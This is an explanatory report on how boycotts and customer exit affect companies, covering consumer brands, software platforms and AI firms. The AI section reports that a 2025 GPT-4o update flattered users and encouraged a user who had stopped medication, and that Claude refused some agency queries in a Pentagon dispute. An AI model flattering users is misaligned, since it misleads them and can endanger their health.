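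Calls for a boycott sometimes even increase sales. In July 2020, the chief executive of Goya Foods, which sells beans and other Latin American groceries, praised President Trump. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a buycott. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* describes research by Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu, which found that Goya's sales rose by 22% even though social media posts about the boycott outnumbered those about the buycott. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

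People also overstate how much they boycott. *Coke, Pepsi or Mecca Cola?* (2017) draws on a survey of 820 Algerian students after the 2004 scandal over American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. It argues that the gap between what people say they boycott and what they buy helps explain why so few campaigns hurt their targets, even though many Americans and Europeans tell pollsters they take part.

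Some boycotts do cause large losses, like the one in which the Korean dairy producer lost almost 8% of its sales. Using weekly scanner data from supermarkets and other large shops, Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie found a bigger effect when Americans boycotted French wine in 2003 over France's opposition to the Iraq war. Sales fell by 26% at the peak and by an average of 13% over six months, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Would Boycotting BP Do Any Good?*. But winemakers had no control over French foreign policy, so they couldn't have given the boycotters what they wanted.

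Bud Light is the best-known case of a large and lasting loss of sales. In April 2023, the beer brand worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, on a small promotion, and conservatives called for a boycott. U.S. sales fell by roughly a quarter within weeks and were still well below their pre-boycott level a year later.

Several things made this boycott unusual. Many of the people who were angry were regular Bud Light drinkers, unlike the PETA activists who never ate at KFC. They could switch easily, since other light beers stood on the same shelf at a similar price. AIER, an American think tank, considers ease of switching the main factor in a boycott's success. People also drink beer in front of friends, who could see which brand they chose, and this probably added to the social pressure and helped sustain the boycott.

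Bud Light also had no lasting buycott to protect it. The company backed away from the promotion, so people who had liked the promotion had little reason to buy more beer in support. Many of the lost drinkers stayed away even after this concession, perhaps because they had found other beers they liked just as well. The boycott may still have served as a warning to other companies.

Target had the opposite experience. Wang points out that it scaled back some merchandise under pressure from anti-LGBTQ groups, and that many shoppers who support LGBTQ rights then stopped shopping there. By July 2026, its sales had not recovered. Wang is commenting on recent events that her 2018–2020 data don't cover, and Target could also have lost sales for other reasons. But the case shows why giving in to one group of customers can be expensive if another group cares just as much about the issue.

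### Which boycotts get counted

The success rates depend heavily on which boycotts researchers can find, and most boycotts never appear in the data. According to Werner's figures, newspapers mentioned about 12 a year between 1990 and 2007. But The Holmes Report (1992), a public relations trade publication, reported that experts thought more than 300 organised boycotts of American companies were under way at any time.

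Suppose activists start 300 boycotts in a year, newspapers report 12, and four of those succeed. The success rate among the reported boycotts is 33%. If one in 20 of the others succeeds, the rate for all 300 is only about 6%. The overall rate could be higher if local businesses give in more easily than national ones, but nobody has a list of the unreported boycotts to check.

McDonnell and King acknowledge that their sample leaves out boycotts with little or no media coverage. They think the targets of these boycotts probably didn't respond, so including them would strengthen the link between coverage and a company's response. If they are right, the omission weakens the measured link and makes boycotts look more successful than they are.

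Newspapers can also report boycotts that never happened. Garrett found reports of 38 consumer boycotts active between 1981 and 1984. He couldn't locate the organisers of five. In three of the other 33 cases, both the managers and the supposed boycott leaders told him there had been no boycott. A database built only from newspaper articles would probably have counted these three as failures.

Other omissions make boycotts look weaker than they are. Boycott leaders told Garrett that they had often turned to a boycott only because managers wouldn't listen to their complaints. Companies that listen may never face one, so the targets in the data are likely to be unusually stubborn. If another 30 companies in the invented year had given in after a private warning, with no boycott to count, customers would have succeeded in about 48 of 330 disputes, or 15%, instead of 6%.

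Even a public dispute can be hard to classify. King records the Toyota case as a boycott already under way, while NewsOne describes it as a threatened boycott. A researcher who included only boycotts that had started might leave out Toyota, one of the clearest successes.

Companies also have reason to hide why they changed their minds, since admitting that a threat worked would invite more threats. The Los Angeles Times' *A Tactic With Mixed Results* describes how loggers in the American Northwest threatened to boycott the Stroh Brewery Company over a television special about the region's ancient forests. Stroh withdrew the $600,000 it had promised the programme. Its chairman insisted that the threat had nothing to do with the decision, and a spokesperson attributed the withdrawal to cost-cutting. A researcher would have to decide whether to count this as a complete success for the loggers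 or as an unrelated budget cut.

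## What have users and advertisers won from software and social media firms?

Disputes with software companies are often better documented than the Stroh case. The companies announce changes in dated posts, and outside firms track app downloads, so it is easier to check whether customers left before or after a decision. The questions for each case below are who left, how many left, what the company changed, and what other pressures it faced.

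### Zoom in 2020

The video-meeting company Zoom is the clearest candidate for having changed a safety decision because customers left. According to Zoom, its daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million at the end of 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, when the pandemic sent people home. Strangers began breaking into meetings and lessons to harass people, which became known as Zoombombing. Zoom's claim to offer end-to-end encryption, which would prevent even Zoom from listening to calls, also turned out to be misleading.

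On 1 April, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologised and stopped work on new features. He promised to spend the next 90 days "shifting all our engineering resources" to trust, safety and privacy, according to BetaNews. This was a substantial change of plan for a company that was booming and competing with Microsoft and Google.

Many organisations dropped Zoom that spring. SpaceX banned it on 28 March, a few days before the freeze, but the largest school bans came after the freeze. Morris (2020) reported in *Zoom stock down after schools and businesses banned the meeting app* that New York City's education department and the school district around Las Vegas had banned it by 6 April. The New York ban covered more than 1.1 million students. Zoom's shares fell by as much as 14.5% on the morning of 6 April. The freeze can't have been a response to these school bans, though Yuan may have expected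 them.

New York's attorney general had already written to Zoom on 30 March, and Digital Trends' *New York Attorney General and Zoom reach agreement on privacy concerns* attributes the 90-day plan to her letter and a class-action lawsuit. Law360's *FTC, Zoom Reach Deal To Settle Claims Over Security Failings* (2020) suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been investigating Zoom since 2019.

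Some of the bans also cost Zoom very little. In *Zoom backlash intensifies as companies from Daimler to BofA institute bans*, Wu, Savov and Nguyen (2020) note that Daimler hadn't been a corporate customer and that Bank of America didn't normally use Zoom internally. Zoom passed 300 million daily participants that same week. Even if every New York student had used Zoom daily, they would have been only about half a percent of its participants in March. Zoom (2020) reported revenue of $663.5 million for the quarter to July, up 355% on a year earlier.

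Customers had a clearer influence on what Zoom did next. Wu and colleagues reported in late April that Yuan was improving security to win back customers who had left. New York's schools returned in May, after a month away, with a one-year contract (Lieberman, 2020, *Zoom Unveils New Privacy and Security Features to Address Hacking Issues*). The contract gave them their own secure domain, and only a meeting's host could invite people or share a screen. The education department said the contract also included confidentiality terms that Zoom had not previously given to individual schools.

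A day later, the attorney general announced a separate agreement covering users nationwide. Zoom would let hosts require passwords and waiting rooms by default, and it would stop sharing user data with Facebook and LinkedIn. New York's schools would therefore have gained some protection even if they had stayed. But they had left, and they came back only after getting extra terms in their contract. That is the strongest evidence in this case that leaving worked, though it falls short of proof.

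Zoom kept to the freeze. By July it had released more than 100 privacy, safety or security features, including stronger encryption and a way to report abusive users, according to CRN India's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan reinforced its commitment to privacy and security standards*. In June, it also agreed to offer end-to-end encryption to free users. Grant (2020) credits this change to members of Congress and the public in *Zoom to offer all users full encryption, bending to pressure*. Free users had no fees to withhold, so complaints probably mattered more here than customer exit.

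In November, the FTC reached a settlement that required Zoom to maintain a comprehensive security programme. By then, New York's schools had returned to Zoom and the company was far larger than before, so customers had less power to make the improvements last. The FTC also alleged that Zoom had misled users about its encryption since at least 2016. Customers had no easy way to discover this, so few could have left because of it earlier.

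### WhatsApp in 2021

In January 2021, WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook, told users to accept new privacy terms by 8 February if they wanted to keep using it. Between 5 and 12 January, people downloaded its competitor Signal 17.8 million times, up from 285,000 the week before, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported by DW. Downloads of Telegram, another competitor, rose from 7.6 million to 15.7 million.

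On 15 January, WhatsApp postponed the deadline to 15 May. This delay better fits the idea that exit mattered than Zoom's freeze does, because the surge in downloads came first. Vanian (2021), in *WhatsApp delays privacy policy changes after users defect to rivals*, directly links the delay to the surge.

But downloads don't show how many people left WhatsApp. Someone can install Signal and keep using WhatsApp, and most people would have had to, since their friends and relatives were still there. WhatsApp had more than 400 million users in India alone. In the first four months of 2021, people installed WhatsApp more than 172 million times, according to The Hindu, and Telegram about 161 million times, according to *WhatsApp Rivals See Nearly 1,200% Growth Ahead of Privacy Policy Deadline* (Chan, 2021). WhatsApp's installs were down from the previous year but still higher than Telegram's or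 Signal's.

WhatsApp also kept the new terms. It used the delay to explain them, and bought full-page newspaper advertisements in India assuring people that it respected their privacy. In May, it dropped the deadline, but NDTV reported that the policy remained in place and that the app would limit some functions for people who refused it. Users had therefore won more time and a milder penalty for refusing.

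WhatsApp users may have had less to win than many of them thought. The company insisted that its privacy policy update didn't expand its ability to share data with Facebook, and WeLiveSecurity (2021) quotes its promise to "clear up the misinformation". But ITPro's *WhatsApp presses ahead with privacy changes despite backlash* describes the update as creating a limited data-sharing agreement between the two. If WhatsApp was right, some people left over a change that wasn't happening, and the company could reasonably respond with an explanation. Customers can leave over a clause they have misread, so a boycott is a poor way to settle what a privacy policy means.

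### Facebook's advertisers in 2020

Facebook's users pay nothing, so campaigners who wanted to withhold money from it had to persuade its advertisers. In June 2020, civil rights groups launched Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign that asked companies to stop buying Facebook advertisements in July in protest at how the company handled hate speech and misinformation.

Hsu and Lutz (2020) report in *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook* that more than 1,000 of Facebook's more than nine million advertisers publicly joined the boycott. The 100 advertisers that had spent the most in the first half of the year spent $221.4 million from 1 to 29 July, down 12%, which implies a fall of about $30 million. Some of these companies may have been cutting their budgets because of the pandemic rather than joining the protest, so the boycott may account for only part of the fall.

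Facebook made its first concessions before July began. About a week after the call for a boycott, nearly 100 brands had announced they would join. Advertising Law Updates' *Facebook Agrees to Prohibit Hate Speech in Ads* describes how Facebook responded with stricter rules on hate speech in advertisements. Facebook's shares had fallen by 8% in a day after the consumer goods company Unilever said it would stop advertising for the rest of the year. Digital Trends reports that Facebook then said it would hide or block hateful posts, even from politicians. Facebook was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the fall in its share price cost shareholders far more than $30 million. If the boycott did cause these changes, investors' fears probably influenced Facebook more than the lost advertising revenue did.

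In July, Facebook promised to appoint a senior executive for civil rights and to let an outside body, the Media Rating Council, audit the tools that keep advertisements away from objectionable posts. The organisers gave two very different accounts of what they had achieved. Stop Hate for Profit says on its website that the campaign forced a series of concessions, including the new executive, a team to study racial bias in algorithms and the publication of a civil rights audit. But after meeting Facebook's leaders in July, the organisers complained in a statement published by the NAACP, one of the groups behind the campaign, that the company had tried to address only their recommendation for a civil rights executive, and wouldn't commit to placing that role at the highest level of management.

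ABC News' *As ad boycott wages on, Facebook civil rights audit* (2020) reports that Facebook's civil rights audit had been running for two years when the company published it, so it shouldn't count as a clear win for the boycott. The boycott might have hastened the audit's release or drawn more attention to it, but it didn't cause Facebook to start it.

Facebook had good reason to expect the advertisers back. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told employees that they would return. Most had promised to stay away only for July, so managers could predict how long the losses would last. A boycott with an end date gives a company little reason to concede, since the customers will come back whatever it does. Unilever's promise to stay away until the end of the year was a greater threat, but it too had an end date. The campaign might have had more influence if advertisers had promised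 to return only when Facebook met a particular demand.

Facebook could also replace much of the lost business. It sells advertising space by auction, so when a large brand drops out, another of the nine million advertisers can buy the space, perhaps at a slightly lower price. This resembles the ultimatum game with competing responders, in which one person's refusal costs the proposer very little.

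### X's advertisers since 2022

Advertisers also left X, then called Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. X later sued over the departures, alleging that advertisers had withheld billions of dollars because they disagreed with its content moderation policies. That allegation isn't a reliable measure of the loss, but the lawsuit shows that the departures mattered to X.

Musk had less reason than Facebook's managers to give in. He had bought Twitter promising fewer limits on speech, and he had taken it off the stock market, so there was no daily share price for a boycott to push down. He resembles William Craig, the Northern Irish minister who resisted even though holding out was damaging.

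In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies. It accused them of an illegal boycott organised through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a small non-profit that the federation had founded. Facebook had promised to work with GARM during the 2020 boycott. Two days after X sued, GARM said it would halt its activities because it couldn't afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

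On 26 March 2026, Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Dallas, dismissed X's case because the company had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. Lost revenue or forced price cuts would not have been enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026).

In a settlement with X announced in July 2026, the federation nevertheless agreed not to revive GARM or set up anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). Although the advertisers had won in court, they no longer had the body that helped them act together. Each company can still decide on its own to stop advertising on X.

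A company could hardly sue hundreds of thousands of separate subscribers, but it could sue the group that organises them. Campaigns against rich companies may therefore need money for lawyers even if they are likely to win. The threat of a lawsuit might also discourage businesses from taking part, or lead them to leave without saying why.

### Plans that companies dropped before launch

Some companies have changed their plans when few or no customers were known to have left. In 2021, Apple announced that it would check the photos people uploaded to iCloud for images of child sexual abuse. Human reviewers would confirm any matches, and Apple would report them to the authorities. Privacy advocates and rights groups objected, and Cult of Mac reports that some Apple employees quietly joined them.

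That September, Apple delayed the plan, citing feedback from "customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others" in a statement quoted by IAPP (2021), a privacy professionals' association. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. When a child safety group asked why in 2023, Apple said scanning could give data thieves new openings and lead to bulk surveillance (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023; IAPP, *Apple details CSAM scanning halt*, 2023).

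Privacy advocates had raised much the same objections, so Apple may have come to agree with them. It also waited more than a year between delaying the plan and dropping it, which would be a slow response to a threat from customers. People also disagree about whether dropping the plan improved safety. Users have less reason to fear surveillance or a false accusation, but Apple gave up a way to find people who collect images of abused children, and those children are among the outsiders who can't influence Apple by cancelling a subscription.

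Microsoft backed down faster over Recall, a feature that regularly takes screenshots so that users can search for anything they have seen on their computer. It announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release a preview on new computers on 18 June. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) explains that early testers found it was easy to steal the database of everything a user had done.

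On 7 June, Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that it would add more encryption. Six days later, it cancelled the general preview and limited Recall to volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) says the company had received "a clear signal" before any customers had the feature. By September, users could also remove Recall, according to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024).

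Recall hadn't been released in June, so nobody could stop using it. But Microsoft was about to sell a new line of computers with Recall as one of their main attractions, and worried customers could have bought other computers. Fear of losing these sales may have contributed to the decision, although the researchers' findings alone gave Microsoft enough reason to fix the feature.

In October 2025, Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, announced a partnership with Flock Safety, a police surveillance company. They planned to connect Flock's system to Community Requests, a tool that lets police ask Ring users for footage. On 8 February 2026, Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for a different feature, which used a network of home cameras to find a lost dog. The idea of so many connected cameras alarmed many viewers, and four days later Ring cancelled the partnership with Flock.

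Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) points out that the lost-dog feature had nothing to do with Flock, and Ring didn't cite the advertisement as its reason for cancelling the partnership. According to iHeart's *Amazon's Ring Cancels Partnership Amid Backlash From Super Bowl Ad* (2026), Ring said the work would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated" and called the cancellation a joint decision. This may be true, but given the timing, the outcry probably played a part too.

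It is less clear how much customers contributed. BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott* describes Ring users who urged others to return their devices, but gives no count of returns. Ring was also under pressure from Senator Edward Markey, who had investigated its doorbells for years and recently written to it about facial recognition. De Boer notes in *Ring Drops Police Surveillance Partnership* that Ring kept Community Requests and a similar partnership with another company, Axon. The police can therefore still ask Ring users for footage.

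Several American cities suspended or ended their own contracts with Flock after Ring's announcement, which Fortune (2026) attributes to growing public concern. These departures may have hurt Flock more than losing the Ring integration, which had never launched, because a city that cancels withdraws both its money and an official endorsement.

Apple, Microsoft and Ring all gave up plans rather than products already in use. Conceding was easier because they had no existing users to disappoint and no revenue from the feature to lose. People who object to a planned product may therefore do best to complain before it launches, when they don't need to leave and the company has less to give up. Zoom's concessions are more impressive because it had to change a service that hundreds of millions of people were using.

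### Contracts that make it harder to give in

A customer can also try to protect itself against a supplier giving in to protesters. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including the military. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Times of Israel, reported that the terms prevent the two companies from halting services. A lawyer at Israel's finance ministry said the officials who wrote the tender had considered the possibility of a halt.

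According to a later Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and summarised by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Google and Amazon can't suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service. Israeli officials included such controls partly because they feared that the companies might give in to employees or shareholders. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations. Google had defended the contract by citing its terms of service, but The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) found that Google's general terms don't cover the deal.

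Microsoft cut off the Israeli military's access to some products after journalists reported that Israel had used the company's cloud to store large numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. The Wire contrasts this with Nimbus, which specifically prohibits Google and Amazon from doing the same.

A responder in the ultimatum game would gain from binding herself to refuse low offers, and a contract like Nimbus similarly binds the supplier to hold out against protesters. Conceding would mean breaking the contract, which gives the company another reason to resist and lets managers tell protesters that they have no choice. If potential boycotters believe this, fewer will join. Protesters would have more influence before a company signs such a contract or when it comes up for renewal.

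### The cases side by side

The entries on who left rely mostly on public announcements and downloads of competing apps, so they show only roughly how many customers the companies lost.

| Case | Who left | What the company changed | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, 2020 | Schools, firms and public bodies, while total use grew | Froze features for 90 days, improved security, gave New York schools extra terms | State and federal investigations, lawsuits, researchers |
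| WhatsApp, 2021 | Unknown; almost 26 million extra downloads of two competitors in a week | Postponed and then dropped the deadline, kept the policy | Press criticism, confusion over the terms |
| Facebook, 2020 | More than 1,000 advertisers, mostly for a month | Tightened rules on hate speech, promised an audit and a civil rights executive | Civil rights groups, falling share price |
| X, since 2022 | Large advertisers; X alleged billions of dollars in lost spending | Sued; the advertisers' joint body closed | Musk's views on speech, which favoured holding out |
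| Apple photo scanning, 2021–2022 | No known departures | Delayed the plan, then dropped it | Rights groups, researchers, employees |
| Microsoft Recall, 2024 | Nobody had the feature yet | Left it off by default, delayed it, made it removable | Security researchers, press |
| Ring and Flock, 2026 | Some Ring users urged returns; several cities left Flock | Ring cancelled the integration, kept other police tools | A senator, press, the stated cost of the work |

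## Do customers ask AI companies for more safety or for less?

Customers have pushed AI companies both for more safety and for less. In April 2025, ChatGPT users complained that an update had made the chatbot flatter them. That August, many complained that OpenAI had taken away a model they liked partly for its warmth. The next year, the US Department of Defense tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department told some of its contractors to stop using Claude as well.

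### Two reversals over GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it praise users and agree with them far too readily. People posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In a post on 2 May, OpenAI said the updated model could also fuel anger and encourage impulsive behaviour. It traced the problem partly to a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to treat such problems as a reason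 to hold back a release.

Users had therefore helped cause the problem they complained about. Someone rating a single answer may well prefer the flattering one and see no harm in it. The harm is easier to notice when thousands of people compare their conversations in public. A company that trains on ratings can gradually make its product less safe even if none of its customers would ask for that.

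On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI said GPT-5 reduced the share of sycophantic replies in its tests from 14.5% to less than 6%. Some users protested because they had built their work around GPT-4o, and others because they felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He soon called its sudden removal a mistake.

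Both reversals came too quickly for lost fees to explain them. A cancelled subscription usually runs until the end of the paid month, so OpenAI's revenue had barely had time to fall. Complaints, bad publicity and the threat of cancellations probably mattered more. Giving in was also easy because OpenAI still had the older versions and could put them back on its servers. In August it restored GPT-4o only for paying users, which is consistent with a fear of losing their fees, though it may also have wanted to limit the cost of running an extra model.

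The August concession lasted six months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that their feedback had shaped the personality of newer models. ChatGPT is so large that 0.1% of its users could still be several hundred thousand people. But if 500,000 subscribers paying $20 a month had all left, OpenAI would have lost $10 million a month, or about 0.5% of its nearly $2 billion in monthly revenue. OpenAI attributed the retirement to low use, but it also had another reason to retire the model, because several families had sued by then, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides.

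### Losing an AI companion

GPT-4o's defenders campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o to make OpenAI restore the model. In China, many users lost AI companions from several companies at about the same time, and *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how those users responded.

In April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence and from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Several large providers restricted or retired the companions that users had created, while others kept theirs running with some changes.

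Yuan and colleagues read 89 discussions on the social network RedNote, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They chose the discussions for variety, so the study can't show how common any view was. Some users cancelled subscriptions, deleted apps or said they would never buy from the provider again. Others called for boycotts, bad reviews and complaints to the authorities.

These users had little business left to withdraw, because the provider had already removed the product they wanted. Some users of Doubao, a ByteDance chatbot, therefore proposed leaving bad reviews for Maoxiang, the company's companion app. Maoxiang's users objected that they had companions too and had nothing to do with ByteDance's decision about Doubao. Others warned that fighting among users would weaken everyone's case.

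People also disagreed about whether ByteDance had a choice. One user argued that the rules couldn't explain Doubao's withdrawal, since more permissive services were still running, and suspected ByteDance of steering people towards Maoxiang. Someone replied that Maoxiang had its own safeguards and was meant for role-play, so the rules might affect it differently. Yuan and colleagues don't settle who was right. The answer matters for a boycott because a company can't concede something the law forbids.

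Attachment also made leaving harder, even though users could copy their conversations to another service. Some found that the companion there no longer seemed to remember their past or spoke in an unfamiliar way. Others were satisfied with the move. Some kept their old accounts in case the original came back. If the most attached users are the least able to leave, a company may receive many angry complaints from them but lose very few of their subscriptions.

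Many of the protesters proposed safeguards themselves, such as stronger protection for minors, time reminders and limits on particular functions, and some said they would have accepted identity checks. They also wanted longer notice, full exports of their data and a way to appeal. Many objected to losing their companions altogether, so a manager would be wrong to treat every protest as a demand for less safety.

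### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* as mass surveillance of American citizens and weapons that can decide to strike a target without direct human oversight. The talks and a $200 million contract collapsed in February 2026, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*.

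The Pentagon could have simply bought from another company, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He made the formal determination on 3 March, which allowed the department to exclude Claude from its contractors' military work as well as its own.

Hours after the announcement, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. One AI company's refusal mattered less because another was willing to sell, as in the ultimatum game with competing responders. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, told Nolan that the companies could have "closed ranks" against the Pentagon but had let the administration play them off against one another.

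After protests from employees and users, Altman said OpenAI was adding a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans to its defence contract. The new terms also covered commercially bought data, such as phone location records. They excluded the National Security Agency and other defence intelligence agencies from the contract unless those agencies signed a separate change to it. Legal experts doubted how enforceable the restrictions were, and one noted that the new language didn't address autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI said its defence contracts ruled out both mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

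If that description is accurate, the Pentagon has accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like the ones it rejected from Anthropic. The difference may be in the exact wording or in who decides when a use breaks the rules. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, also described Anthropic's terms as much stricter than Anthropic does. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

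Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
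| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The California judge, Rita Lin, called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that she left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company outside the disputed contract for refusing those terms and criticising the government in public.

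The appeals court saw the same events differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had found.

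The majority also decided that Anthropic's public statements hadn't caused the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the majority attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a specific contract term. This may be more worrying for safety decisions than a finding of retaliation for speech. A company can avoid such retaliation by keeping quiet, but to keep a limit on military use, it has to refuse any contract that would remove that limit.

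On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But such requests usually fail.

By late November, the pressure had not made Anthropic give up its limits. Even if all $200 million of the lost contract had fallen within the first half of 2026, it would have been only about 1.2% of the company's revenue for those six months. The designation was a larger threat because it also affected contractors. By Anthropic's own estimate, reported in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business. Its revenue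 still grew quickly in the third quarter, and on 19 November its shares ended their first day of trading 17% above the offer price.

Leaving wasn't easy for the Pentagon either. It used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In June, it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), and it had set a deadline of 30 September to end all work with Anthropic. A seven-month exit would give Anthropic plenty of time to find other customers.

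The dispute may have more influence on companies that haven't yet negotiated their terms. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former officials, who argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. They were asking the court to side with Anthropic, so they had reason to stress this danger. OpenAI published its own limits while the designation was in force, which suggests the threat hasn't stopped every company from setting them.

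### What business buyers ask for

Most businesses that buy AI have much less bargaining power than the Pentagon, and different worries. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train models on business customers' data by default, and both offer these customers some protection against copyright claims. A bank has good reason to care whether a chatbot leaks its records or gives its customers bad advice, but less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone attack a power station, because most of the damage would fall on others.

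Some businesses also have to follow their own customers' rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that military contractors may have to identify where they use Anthropic's products, report that use to the government, and end it if the Pentagon tells them to. The duty covers work done for the government, and whether it extends to a contractor's general office software depends on the case. A contractor choosing between two equally good models might therefore avoid Claude altogether to save trouble, even if its managers approved of Anthropic's firm limits on use.

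Buyers who do want a safer model have to rely on signals such as test scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer simulation of this market with six AI companies and 51 groups of customers. The customers choose partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on what the models can do.

In the simulation, the tests give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers' needs justify. Later in a run, as organisations become a larger share of the customers, the tests also give too little weight to safety. A company that invests to raise its scores will then spend too little on the safety its buyers need. Negative news coverage after an accident makes more of a company's users look at alternatives.

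Dave and colleagues chose the simulated customers' needs and reactions themselves and present the results as hypotheses, so the simulation isn't evidence that real businesses want more safety or leave after accidents. But it shows how buyers could want safety and still reward a company for something else. Better safety tests would help these buyers but wouldn't change the mind of a customer who wanted fewer restrictions.

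### When competition pays for safety

Businesses that build an AI model into their products can lose customers when it makes mistakes, which gives them another reason to care about its safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much investment in safety this would lead to when at least two competing firms use one provider's AI system. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose AI chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

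The players act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the price of access.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

In this economic model, an AI provider and the firms that buy its system all want to maximise profit. AI lowers the firms' costs, but accidents bring fines or damage their reputations. More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every firm, though each firm's own data suits its needs better. In the main version of the model, the provider pays nothing for accidents, so it invests in safety only because firms will pay more for a safer system.

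Suppose that doubling the safety training halves the cost of accidents. Write *S* for the total level of safety training behind a firm's product, λ for the price of each extra unit, *b* for the size of the accident penalty and *A* for how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs. The firm then chooses *S* to make the sum of its accident losses and its training costs as small as possible:

*A* × *b* / *S* + λ × *S*.

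The best choice is

*S* = √(*A* × *b* / λ).

Customers affect the result through *b*, which reflects how hard they punish a firm for each accident. If *b* doubles, the firm aims for about 41% more safety training, because its target grows with the square root of *b*. Customers who don't notice or don't mind accidents make *b* smaller and give the firm less reason to invest.

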